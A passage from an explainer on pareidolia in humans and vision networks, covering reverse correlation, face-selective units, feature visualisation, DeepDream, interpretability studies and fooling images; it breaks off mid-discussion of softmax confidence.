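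The probability of seven in 100,000 is for one position and one size of the template. A large image offers a great many of both, so chance matches could still explain why people report faces so often. Structure in the noise can also make faces more common. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* describes people looking for faces in mirror-symmetric noise. In the feature model, a suitable eye on the left of such an image guarantees one on the right, which removes one of the four coincidences. A single region passes with a probability of about 0.09 at the peak, so mirroring should make faces roughly 11 times as common.

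The position of the peak depends on details of the model, such as its treatment of left and right eyes as different kinds of feature. If they were the same kind, each region would need to be free of two wrong kinds instead of three, and the exponent would be 12λ. The peak would then move to λ = 1/3, but faces would still be most common at an intermediate density.

### Do people and detectors show the peak?

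Hamilton and colleagues tested the prediction on 14 people. They filtered random noise with nine different filter widths; wider filters let through finer waves. Each person saw 90 images three times and each time typed how many faces they saw, from zero to nine. Animal faces counted, and the participants knew that there were no correct answers.

Participants saw the most faces, on average, at a filter width of 16. Every participant had a peak at or near that width, including one who reported difficulty recognising people's faces and saw fewer faces than most. Each half of the participants viewed a different set of random images, and the two groups' results did not differ significantly, so the peak wasn't due to a few images that happened to look like faces.

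In the finest noise, people's response times fell much less than the number of faces they reported, which is evidence against the idea that they reported fewer faces because they gave up looking. Eyesight could also explain the drop, because people are less sensitive to very fine detail. To check, Hamilton and colleagues showed the images at half size to two more people. Shrinking an image makes all of its detail finer to the eye, so if eyesight caused the peak in reported faces, the peak should have moved towards coarser noise. The results followed a similar trend to the full-size ones, although a test on two people is a weak control.

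The peak itself is only modest evidence for the models, because almost any detector that requires several features and rejects clutter will find few faces in a soft blur, few in dense static and more in between. Neither model predicted a width of 16, and Hamilton and colleagues adjusted the template model's tolerance afterwards to fit the human results.

Hamilton and colleagues gave 5,000 noise images to their fine-tuned detectors and counted every box with a confidence above 10%. These detectors also found the most faces in noise of middling complexity. They did not report the same test for RetinaFace before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether a modern detector shows this peak without the extra training. The Viola–Jones detector from 2001, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles instead of using a neural network, also peaked at middling complexity. So a detector evidently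 doesn't need to learn from illusory faces, or resemble the human visual system very closely, to show the peak.

A shared peak also doesn't mean that people and detectors found the same faces. Comparing the detector's boxes with the places where people saw faces would settle this, but the participants typed only a number.

### How averaging noise reveals a template

A count of faces doesn't reveal what made the noise look like one. Psychologists can find out by working backwards from an observer's answers to the noise that produced them, a technique called reverse correlation. The result is a classification image, the average difference between noise images that drew one answer and noise images that drew another. For pure noise, the procedure is:

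1. Generate a large number of noise images.
2. Record whether the observer answers "face" or "no face" to each.
3. Average all the "face" images pixel by pixel, and separately average all the "no face" images.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

If a pixel makes the answer "face" more likely when it is bright, it will be brighter on average in the "face" pile. A pixel that doesn't affect the answers will have about the same average brightness in both piles, so it cancels out.

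In a simple example, an observer views random two-pixel images and answers "yes" whenever the left pixel is brighter than the right. In the "yes" images, the left pixel is, on average, brighter than its overall mean, and the right pixel is darker by the same amount. The "no" images show the reverse. Subtracting the average "no" image from the average "yes" image gives a positive number on the left and an equally large negative number on the right, which correctly describes the observer's rule.

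The method works exactly for any linear observer, meaning one who multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the products and answers "face" if the total exceeds a criterion. Call the noise image x, the weights w and the total w·x. The weights are the observer's template. Any noise image can be split into a scaled copy of the template and a remainder r:

x = (w·x / |w|²) w + r

The remainder is at right angles to the template, which means that w·r is zero and r has no effect on the answer. In white noise with a bell-shaped distribution of brightness, parts of the image at right angles to each other are also independent. Knowing the observer's answer therefore tells us nothing about r, and r averages to zero in both piles. What remains after the subtraction is

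average("face") − average("no face") = w × (m₁ − m₀) / |w|²,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average totals in the "face" and "no face" piles. Since the observer answers "face" only to the higher totals, m₁ is larger than m₀. The classification image is therefore the template multiplied by a positive number.

The criterion affects only the size of that number. Two people with the same template will produce the same pattern even if one says "face" to 10% of the images and the other to 50%. This makes the classification image much more informative than the raw rates of 34% and 44%. If a person is guessing, their answers are unrelated to the pixels, and the average difference approaches zero as trials accumulate.

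But many trials are necessary. For a linear observer who says "face" half of the time and weights all pixels equally strongly, the template only becomes as large as the random error after about 1.6 trials per pixel. That is about 2,200 trials for the 1,376 pixels in Schyns and colleagues' example, and a clear picture needs several times more. Real people also answer inconsistently, which weakens the template further. *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (2022) says that experiments with pure noise typically needed thousands of trials per person. Researchers later cut this to several hundred by adding the noise to a blurred picture of a face.

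The more serious limitation is that many observers aren't linear. An observer might answer "yes" whenever two particular pixels match, whether both are bright or both are dark. The answers depend entirely on the noise, but each pixel is bright in half of the "yes" images and dark in the other half, so the classification image is blank. To remedy this, Schyns and colleagues describe relating the answers to pairs of pixels, then triples, and so on. But 1,376 pixels form 946,000 pairs, far more than anyone could estimate from one person's answers.

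A similar problem arises when an observer accepts a face anywhere in the image. Some of the "face" images will have eyes near the top left and others near the bottom right, so averaging them produces a blur. Asking observers to look for one face that fills the frame avoids much of this problem.

### What people's templates look like

Gosselin and Schyns used reverse correlation to recover the S and the smile that their observers had reported, which is good evidence that the answers depended on the noise. It doesn't show that the observers vividly saw an S. Someone who picked the most S-like images, without seeing a convincing letter in any of them, could produce the same template.

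*Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* reports an experiment on faces by Rieth and colleagues. When an oval outline suggested a head, people responded to simple arrangements of noise in the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. Outer features such as ears didn't matter. This arrangement resembles the feature model's template quite closely, but the experiment doesn't test the model's assumption that any misplaced feature rules out a face.

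Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014), in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*, used such templates in a computer vision system. Random pixels almost never form anything like a car, so the researchers drew random values for the features that vision software calculates from an image, and used an algorithm to turn those values into a picture. Unlike white noise, the resulting pictures contain blobs and edges. Online workers judged pictures made from 150,000 of these random samples. For each category, the researchers averaged the features of the pictures that workers accepted and subtracted the average for those they rejected.

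The template for a car looked like a vehicle on a dark road under a lighter sky. The researchers used the templates to find objects in real photographs. With features from a CNN, the television template had an average precision of 23.8%, compared with 2.6% for chance. The bottle template barely beat chance, at 6.0% against 4.5%, partly because it was biased toward blue objects. So people's guesses about noise contain information about what real objects look like, but the amount varies a lot between categories.

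Templates based on HOG, a hand-designed description of the edges in each part of an image, also worked, and the one for televisions had an AP of 27.0%. So the CNN's features, which were learned from photographs of objects and might have made object-like patterns more common in the noise, can't explain the whole result.

Templates also differed by country. When looking for sports balls, workers in India produced a red template, and workers in the United States produced an orange or brown one. Vondrick and colleagues suggest that the Indian workers were imagining cricket balls and the Americans basketballs or footballs. If so, what people find in noise depends on what they have seen before, as it does for networks.

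### A million noise images and the digit 8

In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) applied the method to classifiers. They trained a small CNN on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, and it correctly classified 99.2% of new digits. They then gave it a million white noise images and averaged the images it assigned to each digit.

The network labelled most of the noise as 8. Borji and Lin suggest that this is because 8 shares a lot of its structure with other digits. The network could not answer "no digit", whereas the people in the face experiments could answer "no face". A network that had this option and was trained on images both with and without digits would match those experiments more closely.

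People can easily recognize the averages for the digits 0 to 7. When Borji and Lin gave the averages back to the network, it classified every average correctly except the 8, which it labelled 2. They repeated the experiment with logistic regression, a much simpler classifier that calculates one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit. It classified 92.46% of new digits correctly, but its averages looked nothing like digits. Borji and Lin took this contrast as a hint that CNNs may extract features in the same way as human vision.

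Another of their results makes that interpretation hard to accept. They used each set of ten averages as a classifier on its own. To classify a real digit, they multiplied it pixel by pixel with each average, summed the products and chose the digit with the highest total. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Templates used to classify real digits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the CNN (look like digits) | 25.8% |
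| Noise averages from logistic regression (do not look like digits) | 47.6% |
| Average real image of each digit | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression's own weights | 83.8% |

The templates that people could recognise did much worse than the ones they couldn't, which fits how the two classifiers work. Logistic regression is a linear observer, so its noise averages consist of the weights it uses plus random error. With ten digits instead of two answers, each average is a mixture of several digits' weights, which is one reason the averages do worse than the weights themselves. A CNN is not linear, so its noise averages leave out everything it does with combinations of pixels. The fall from 99.2% to 25.8% suggests that they leave out most of what makes it accurate.

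So a template's appearance may be a poor guide to how well it describes the way a system works. Whether a template looks right depends partly on how smooth it is. The CNN pools its filters' results over neighbouring positions, which probably makes its averages smoother and easier for people to read. Logistic regression can give neighbouring pixels very different weights, and the resulting speckle is hard to read even when it's useful. This difference in smoothness seems a likelier explanation for the contrast than a mechanism shared with human vision.

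The CNN's templates still capture part of what the network responds to, though not the part that explains its accuracy. They classify digits at more than twice the rate of chance, and Borji and Lin used classification images to influence a network's decisions.

Making the noise more realistic can also make the templates look better than they should. White noise is an inefficient way to find digits, so Borji and Lin built noise from small wave patterns, in combinations learned from the training images. The averages looked more like digits, and their accuracy rose from 25.8% to 35.5%. But the proof for linear observers requires white noise. If neighbouring pixels tend to vary together, the average difference is proportional to Cw instead of w, where C is the table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. When that table comes from images of digits, it pulls the template towards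 digit-like shapes even if the classifier's weights don't have them. Researchers can correct for this by multiplying the average difference by the inverse of C, which works well when there is enough data.

### Why the method fails on photographs

The method did less well on photographs. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, and the white noise averages for a CNN trained on it did not resemble the categories. They still classified 23.71% of the test photographs correctly, not far behind the 28.69% Borji and Lin got with the average photograph of each category. Borji and Lin suggest that the photographs are less consistently aligned than the digits. A handwritten 3 is upright and centred, while a dog can face either way and stand anywhere in the frame, so no single template fits dogs well.

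On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method almost completely failed. Borji and Lin gave a million noise images to several pretrained networks. The best result came from ResNet152, whose averages classified 0.18% of real photographs correctly (90 of 50,000), compared with 0.1% for chance.

Most categories had no noise images to average. ResNet152 never used 564 of its 1,000 categories. SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet, two other CNNs, each left 999 empty, giving all million images the same label. The experiment therefore produced only one average for each of those two networks, with no other category to compare it to. A label that a network gives to every noise image shows its default output for unfamiliar input, but very little about the features it uses to classify photographs.

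The noise was also unlike the networks' training images. To save computation, Borji and Lin used noise images of 32 by 32 pixels, while the networks had trained on photographs of 224 by 224. They thought larger noise images or more samples might help. More samples would reduce the random error, but the number needed grows quickly with image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. By the earlier arithmetic, the template for a single yes-or-no question would need about 240,000 noise images just to be as strong as its random error, even for a linear observer. A category that the network assigns to one noise image in a million would need far more.

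More samples would not make a network linear either. If a network recognises a dog in many positions and poses, averaging will blur them together however many images there are. A method that computes an image to excite a chosen unit, instead of waiting for random noise to excite it, can therefore reveal features that averaging misses.

### Asking a narrower question

Reverse correlation works better on deep networks when the question is narrower. *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces* (2021) retrained VGG-Face, a CNN trained to recognise people, to classify faces as male or female, using 21,458 pictures of 52 people. The network and human observers then classified versions of a single face that looked neither male nor female, each with random wave patterns added. Subtracting the average "male" noise from the average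 "female" noise gave one classification image for the network and one for people.

The network and people used similar information. This is better evidence of similarity than the readable digits, because the researchers compared the network's template with one they had measured in people, using the same task and kind of noise.

The design also avoids the problems that made the ImageNet experiment fail. The face is always in the same place, so the template doesn't blur. An ambiguous face is close to the border between the two answers, so small amounts of noise can produce either one, and both answers get some images. Near that border, the network's response to small changes may also be roughly linear, even though the network as a whole is not.

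Because the noise is added to a face, the experiment measures which parts of a face make it look male or female, and the starting face limits what the template can look like. The experiment does not test whether VGG-Face would respond to a face-like arrangement in pure noise, as people apparently do. Testing that would require a network with a "no face" option and images with no face underneath the noise, and the network's template would have to match one from people who had done the same task.

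## What do the face and pattern features inside a network respond to?

Some units in vision networks respond more to faces than to anything else in a researcher's test set, and a few do so before the network has had any training. Finding such a unit shows only that its average response is higher for faces than for the other images tested. Researchers have generated images that strongly excite a unit to study what in a face produces the response, and have switched units off to test whether the network's output depends on them.

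### How a unit qualifies as face-selective

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) used a test modelled on experiments with monkeys. The test included 260 greyscale pictures in each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The categories had similar brightness, contrast, size and position, so a unit could not separate faces from the rest by brightness alone.

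The network was AlexNet, an early and much-studied CNN with five convolutional layers. The fifth layer has 256 filters, each of which produces a map of 13 by 13 positions. Baek and colleagues counted every position in every map as a separate unit, for a total of 43,264. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to 200 of the faces than to any non-face category, by a margin that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

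They also measured how selective each unit was:

FSI = (average response to faces − average response to non-faces) / √((σ²_face + σ²_non-face) / 2)

Here σ² is the variance of the unit's responses within each group. This face-selectivity index is essentially d′, with the unit's response as the evidence. It matters because the significance test is easy to pass. With 200 pictures per category, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation is enough. A detector that used only such a unit, with its criterion midway between the two averages, would detect about 57% of faces and mistake about 43% of other pictures for faces.

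### Networks trained with and without faces

Face units are least surprising in a network whose training task includes faces. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), trained networks to identify people and categorise objects at the same time. The networks developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in their design required it. The dual-task network that Gupta and Dobs later tested for pareidolia was trained in the same way.

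Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, instead removed faces from the training set. They ran face-detection software over ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, and two people then checked the pictures by eye. The team excluded any picture in which either person found a human or primate face, a cartoon or a human-like artefact. They trained an AlexNet on the remaining 662,619 pictures, which covered 736 categories.

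The study looked for face-selective channels instead of single units. A channel's response is the average over one filter's whole feature map. A channel counted as face-selective if faces excited it significantly more than any of 204 kinds of object did.

| | Ordinary AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels, out of 256 | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces, relative to the next-highest category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
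| Faces correctly categorised as faces | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

For the last two rows, Xu and colleagues trained new output layers on pictures that did include faces. The features learned from objects were evidently good enough for both tasks, and slightly better than the ordinary network's for telling people apart. But the two channels were only weakly selective for faces, which excited them just 29% more than the runner-up category did. They also responded about equally to upright and upside-down faces, whereas the ordinary network's channels responded more to upright ones. Five more networks trained without faces each had one or two such channels, so the result didn't depend on a single training run.

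The images "without faces" presumably still included dogs and cats, because the screening targeted humans and other primates. Over a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Hamilton and colleagues found that training a detector on animal faces produces a fair amount of pareidolia, so the two channels may have developed partly from the dog images.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) report some evidence against this explanation in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*. They took five networks trained on objects, retrained only the last layer to answer "face" or "object", and tested them on 300 pictures of illusory faces. The networks called 13% to 20% of these pictures faces, compared with 5% to 7% of ordinary objects. In a second experiment, the effect persisted when the original training set contained no animals.

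For the most susceptible network, 20% against 6% gives a d′ of about 0.7, which is far above YOLOv8's 0.02 but still low. The pictures with and without illusory faces came from different collections, so they probably differed in other ways too. Zhao and colleagues also assume that networks trained on ImageNet were not exposed to human faces, because the dataset's curators have blurred them. However, Baek and colleagues and Gupta and Dobs describe ImageNet as containing faces but having no category for them.

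The effects of extra training on faces are clearer. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (2026) varied how many people a network learned to identify and how many pictures it had of each. Both contributed to the face inversion effect, the drop in performance when faces are upside down. Earlier work cited in the paper found that networks trained on inverted faces do better on inverted ones, so the inversion effect seems to depend on the orientation of the training pictures.

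A network trained heavily on faces may still not rely on the features people use. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, trained a network to identify 2,000 computer-generated people, using a database of 26 million images. They then randomly varied either a face's three-dimensional shape or its texture (the colouring of its surface). People tend to see a slightly different person when the shape changes, but the same person when the texture changes. The network, by contrast, still identified every face with altered shape, but its performance dropped by about 55% when the texture varied. With five times as much shape variation, the faces were grotesque, yet the network still accepted 97% of them as one of the two people tested and 94% as the other.

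Other face networks are more sensitive to shape. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that two of them detected changes in both the parts of a face and their arrangement.

### Face units in a network that has learned nothing

Baek and colleagues also tested untrained AlexNet networks with random weights. Across 100 of these networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer (about 0.6%) were face-selective, with a standard deviation of 63. The share was 0.008% in the first layer and rose with each layer.

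These units also responded more to faces from other collections than to objects. They responded no more to scrambled faces than to objects, so facial parts alone can't explain their preference for faces. Their average selectivity did not differ significantly from that of 158 neurons recorded in monkeys, although the two distributions had different shapes. A simple classifier trained on the responses of 465 face-selective units separated faces from objects nearly as well as one that used the whole layer.

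Random weights can produce face-selective units because pictures of faces resemble one another, so even a random network turns them into similar patterns of activity. Each unit computes a different random function of the picture, and among 43,264 such functions, a few will happen to give higher values to that tight cluster than to anything else. If this explanation is right, other categories whose pictures cluster tightly should also have selective units. Baek and colleagues found such units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, including gazanias, which are daisy-like flowers. The more tightly a category's pictures clustered in the fifth layer's activity, the more selective units it tended to have (a correlation of 0.59).

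In one of the paper's analyses, 465 units were selective for faces and 772 for horns, so faces weren't the most favoured of the original six categories. The horn units aren't good evidence that AlexNet has an innate horn detector, and the same caution applies to the face units. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* notes that other researchers have reported units in untrained networks that are selective for the number of items in a picture.

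The untrained network shows that face-selectivity requires neither experience of faces nor a mechanism specifically for them, so a face-selective cell need not have evolved or learned to detect faces. It does not show that an untrained network detects faces, because Baek and colleagues replaced the layers that produce AlexNet's answers with a classifier trained on labelled faces. Units selective for other objects supported face detection about as well, which makes it hard to argue that the face units have a special role.

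It also doesn't show that brains get their face cells this way. Baek and colleagues describe a possible starting point that experience would then refine, and they acknowledge that genes may control how the initial wiring develops.

The effect of training on these units depended on the pictures and their labels. Selectivity fell after training on a version of ImageNet with few faces. It also fell with ordinary ImageNet, where many pictures contain faces but no category requires the network to recognise them, so exposure to faces was apparently not enough to preserve selectivity. Selectivity rose when Baek and colleagues added a labelled face category. The number of face-selective units fell in all three cases, but with the labelled category the remaining units detected faces better than those in the untrained network.

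### Drawing what excites a unit

A category test can only compare a unit's responses to the pictures it includes. A unit that responds more to faces than to chairs and horns might respond even more to a pair of dark spots on an oval, but the test would not show this unless it included that image. Feature visualisation searches for such images automatically by generating one that strongly activates the unit.

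The method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes:

1. Start with an image x of random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation, a(x).
3. Calculate the gradient, ∇a(x), which gives for every pixel how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η sets the size of the step.
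5. Repeat hundreds of times.

For a linear unit, where a(x) = w·x, the gradient is w at every step. The image becomes the starting noise plus a growing multiple of w, the same template that a classification image recovers. For a nonlinear unit, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the search can build up a combination of features that random noise would almost never contain, such as an eye above a snout.

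Without constraints, the procedure usually produces something like coloured static. A picture has tens of thousands of pixels, and a tiny change to each can add up to a huge change in activation without forming anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore add constraints. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* lists several, including penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, and slightly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image before each step. Shifting favours large shapes such as curves, which still work after the image moves, over speckle that works only at one exact alignment. A stronger constraint limits the search to images from a second network trained to generate realistic pictures.

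Olah and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that simple methods of this kind produce state-of-the-art images. But the constraints also change what the image shows. For example, a unit with two input pixels and an activation of 5x₁ − 3x₂ responds to contrast between a bright left pixel and a dark right one. Subtracting ½(x₁² + x₂²) stops the pixel values from growing forever, and the best image is then (5, −3), which matches the unit's weights. Also subtracting (x₁ − x₂)², a penalty on differences between neighbours, changes the best image to (1.8, 0.2). Both pixels are now bright, and the image has lost most of the contrast that the unit still responds to.

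Researchers choose the penalty, and Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization* points out that they tend to keep an adjustment only if it makes the images easier to understand. A clear picture of an eye may therefore partly reflect their decision to stop adjusting once they could see an eye.

Baek and colleagues used an image generator trained on ImageNet to find the preferred images of face-selective units in the untrained network, and these images had face-like layouts. This is weak evidence on its own, because such a generator adds realistic structure whatever the unit responds to. A second method, which built images from random light and dark blobs without a trained generator, also produced face-like layouts. That result is more convincing, although the researchers scored the images' resemblance to faces using the same 200 faces they had used to select the units.

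### DeepDream

In 2015 Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google described a variant that became famous as DeepDream. It starts from a photograph instead of noise. The program runs the photograph through the network, picks a layer, and changes the photograph to strengthen whatever responses that layer already has, rather than targeting a chosen unit.

A common way to do this is to increase half the sum of the squared activations, S = ½(a₁² + a₂² + …). The gradient of S is

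∇S = a₁∇a₁ + a₂∇a₂ + …

Each unit shifts the image towards the pattern that activates it most, in proportion to its current activation. If part of a cloud gives a "snout" unit an activation of 4 and a "wheel" unit an activation of 1, the snout unit's shift has four times the weight. The next version of the image looks slightly more like a snout, which raises the snout unit's activation further. After enough rounds, a snout is clearly visible in the cloud.

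Dogs turn up so often because the training set requires the network to distinguish over a hundred breeds. This takes many units for muzzles, ears and fur, so a vague swirl is likely to excite at least one of them weakly. Eyes probably appear everywhere because a dark disc with a bright ring is a small, simple pattern that most of the animals in ImageNet share, and almost any texture contains rough versions of it.

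People often call DeepDream algorithmic pareidolia, and the comparison is partly apt. The program starts from an accidental resemblance, and what it finds depends on what the network has learned. But the differences are bigger, because DeepDream changes the image, while a person who sees a dog in a cloud does not. It redraws the cloud until it looks like a dog to people as well as to the network.

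DeepDream can also start without a false positive. The first response to the swirl can be far too weak to affect the network's answer, and the network might correctly label the untouched photograph "sky". In signal detection terms, DeepDream amplifies evidence well below the criterion. It therefore shows which patterns a layer can respond to, but very little about which ones the network would report.

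### When the picture and the unit disagree

Feature visualisation is misleading when a unit's preferred image differs from what the unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which this happens.

Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image of the kind that feature visualisation produces. Then wire up three more units, where k is a very large number:

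B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. A variation on the circuit made units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the whole last layer of Inception V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used a different method to give all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without reducing the network's accuracy.

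The more important result concerns an ordinary network, since few people would deliberately alter their own in this way. Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the last layer of an unmodified Inception V1, where each unit corresponds to a known category. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They scaled the similarity between activations so that 1 means as similar as for two photographs from the same category, and 0 means as similar as for photographs from different categories. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

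A picture of a cat's face in odd colours might reasonably differ from a photograph in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colour. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain this way. They suggest that the visualisation activates the "cat" unit through largely different intermediate activity than photographs do. The test covers only units in the last layer of one network, so visualisations of units in earlier layers could score higher.

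Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no visualisation based on maxima and minima can guarantee correct predictions about an arbitrary network. For example, suppose two units each respond to a single number x between 0 and 1, one with an activation of x and the other with x²⁰. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. But at x = 0.9 the first has an activation of 0.9 and the second about 0.12. Visualisations may still be informative for the networks people actually train, but whether they are has to be measured.

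### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

The direct way to measure how well visualisations explain a unit is to show them to people and ask what the unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a unit (here, a whole channel of Inception V1) and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. One photograph excited the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, which made the task as easy as possible.

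With synthetic reference images, people chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images do carry information. But when the references were photographs that strongly excited the unit, accuracy was 92% and people answered nearly four seconds faster. Experts did no better than anyone else, and units hand-picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones.

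Supporters of feature visualisation could reasonably reply that photographs mix features together. A unit that responds to dogs' faces may be responding to the eyes alone. Photographs of whole dogs can't separate the two, but a synthetic image might. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

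People with synthetic reference images answered correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 66% to 67% for people with photographs or a mix of both. Synthetic images were therefore no better at isolating causes, which was supposed to be their advantage. People with no references were correct 60% of the time, presumably because they assumed that the main object mattered.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. For every model that had both photographs and synthetic images, the photographs helped people predict the units' responses better. Units were no easier to predict in larger models or models trained on more data, and those in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict than GoogLeNet's.

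The most damaging result came when the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the ImageNet photograph that activated a unit most with one from around the 99th percentile of its activations, which is still a strong response. Accuracy with synthetic references then fell almost to chance. A visualisation therefore helps predict a unit's very strongest responses but is almost no help with those just below them. This makes visualisations less useful for studying pareidolia, because a socket probably activates a face unit less than the best face in the dataset does. However, none of these experiments looked at face units separately, and those may be easier to predict than most.

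### Features that spread across units

Single units may be the wrong thing to explain. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge that their method assumes each feature has its own unit, although a network could instead encode features in combinations of units. For example, if one unit responds to eyes and wheels and another to eyes and buttons, strong activity in both is a good sign of an eye, even though neither unit responds only to eyes.

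Sparse autoencoders are a method for finding such combinations. Write the activity of a layer as a list of numbers, a. The method learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each a pattern of activity across units, and describes every a as a sum of them with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on that can't be negative. It chooses the directions and strengths to minimise

|a − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

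The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once. In the example, equal activity in both units could mean "a wheel and a button" or "an eye". If all the directions have length 1, the wheel and button need a total strength of 2 and the eye needs 1.41, so the second term is smaller for the eye.

A direction found like this has the same weaknesses as a single unit. A researcher still has to work out what it responds to, usually from the photographs that activate it most. It can also reconstruct a layer's activity very well but have little influence on the network's output.

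### Does the feature cause the answer?

Researchers can test whether a feature matters by removing it. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024), researchers silenced a network's face-selective units and measured how much its recognition of different categories suffered. Categories that had excited those units more tended to lose more accuracy (a correlation of −0.61). Silencing only the most selective 1% of units in each layer gave a similar correlation of −0.54.

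In another test, the researchers silenced face-selective units in the first five layers but not the sixth. The sixth layer's response to faces dropped sharply relative to its response to other categories. So the face-selective units in successive layers form something like a pathway, which a list of those units could not show.

This is much better evidence than selectivity alone, and the face units in Baek and colleagues' random networks have not been tested this way. But *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) warns that single-lesion experiments can be insufficient to establish causes, or even biased. One reason is that networks often have spare capacity. If two groups of units both carry information about eyes, silencing either group alone may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Silencing too many units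 has the opposite problem, since the damage may disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with faces.

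## Why do networks give confident answers to images that look meaningless to people?

The kind of search used in feature visualisation can also target a network's final answer. It often produces a fooling image, which the network labels with near certainty although people can't recognise anything in it. Fooling images exist partly because a classifier's confidence only reflects how each category scores relative to the others, and partly because of how those scores behave on images unlike the training data.

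### Images evolved for confidence

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made the best-known examples of such images using AlexNet and a program modelled on evolution, with no person judging the images. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the program kept the image that had received the highest confidence from AlexNet so far. It repeatedly picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly and ran the result through AlexNet. The new image replaced the current best in any category where it scored higher.

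The results depended on how the program stored an image. One version stored every pixel separately, and its images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across categories was only 21.59%, although 45 categories had an image that scored at least 99%. The other version stored a formula that calculates each pixel's colour from its position. Small changes to the formula tend to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. These images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, which is similar to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs.

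The patterns contained features of the objects AlexNet reported. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. People would not have named these objects unprompted, but they could often see the connection once they knew the label. Many images repeated one element, and deleting some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. So AlexNet apparently responded to parts of an object even when they did not form a whole, much as the macaque face cells still preferred illusory faces after the quarters of the images had been shuffled.

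Nguyen and colleagues also tested the images on other networks. A second network with the same design but different random starting weights gave the same label to about 64% of the patterned images. Both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6% of cases. AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on about 17% to 21% of images, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. Different networks evidently learn some of the same fragments, but the extreme confidence was mostly specific to the network used in the search.

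Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fooling images exist because a classifier divides all possible images into regions, one for each category, while its training photographs occupy only a tiny part of each region. An image can be deep inside the "baseball" region and still look nothing like a photograph of a baseball. They tried adding a category for fooling images and retraining. With ImageNet, the network's median confidence in newly evolved fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula as the fooling images in the new category, so it had largely learned to recognise images made that way. With handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining didn't help.

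### What 99% confidence means

Classifiers usually convert their scores to percentages with a function called softmax. If the scores are f₁, f₂ and so on, the confidence in category k is

pₖ = e^(fₖ) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂) + …).

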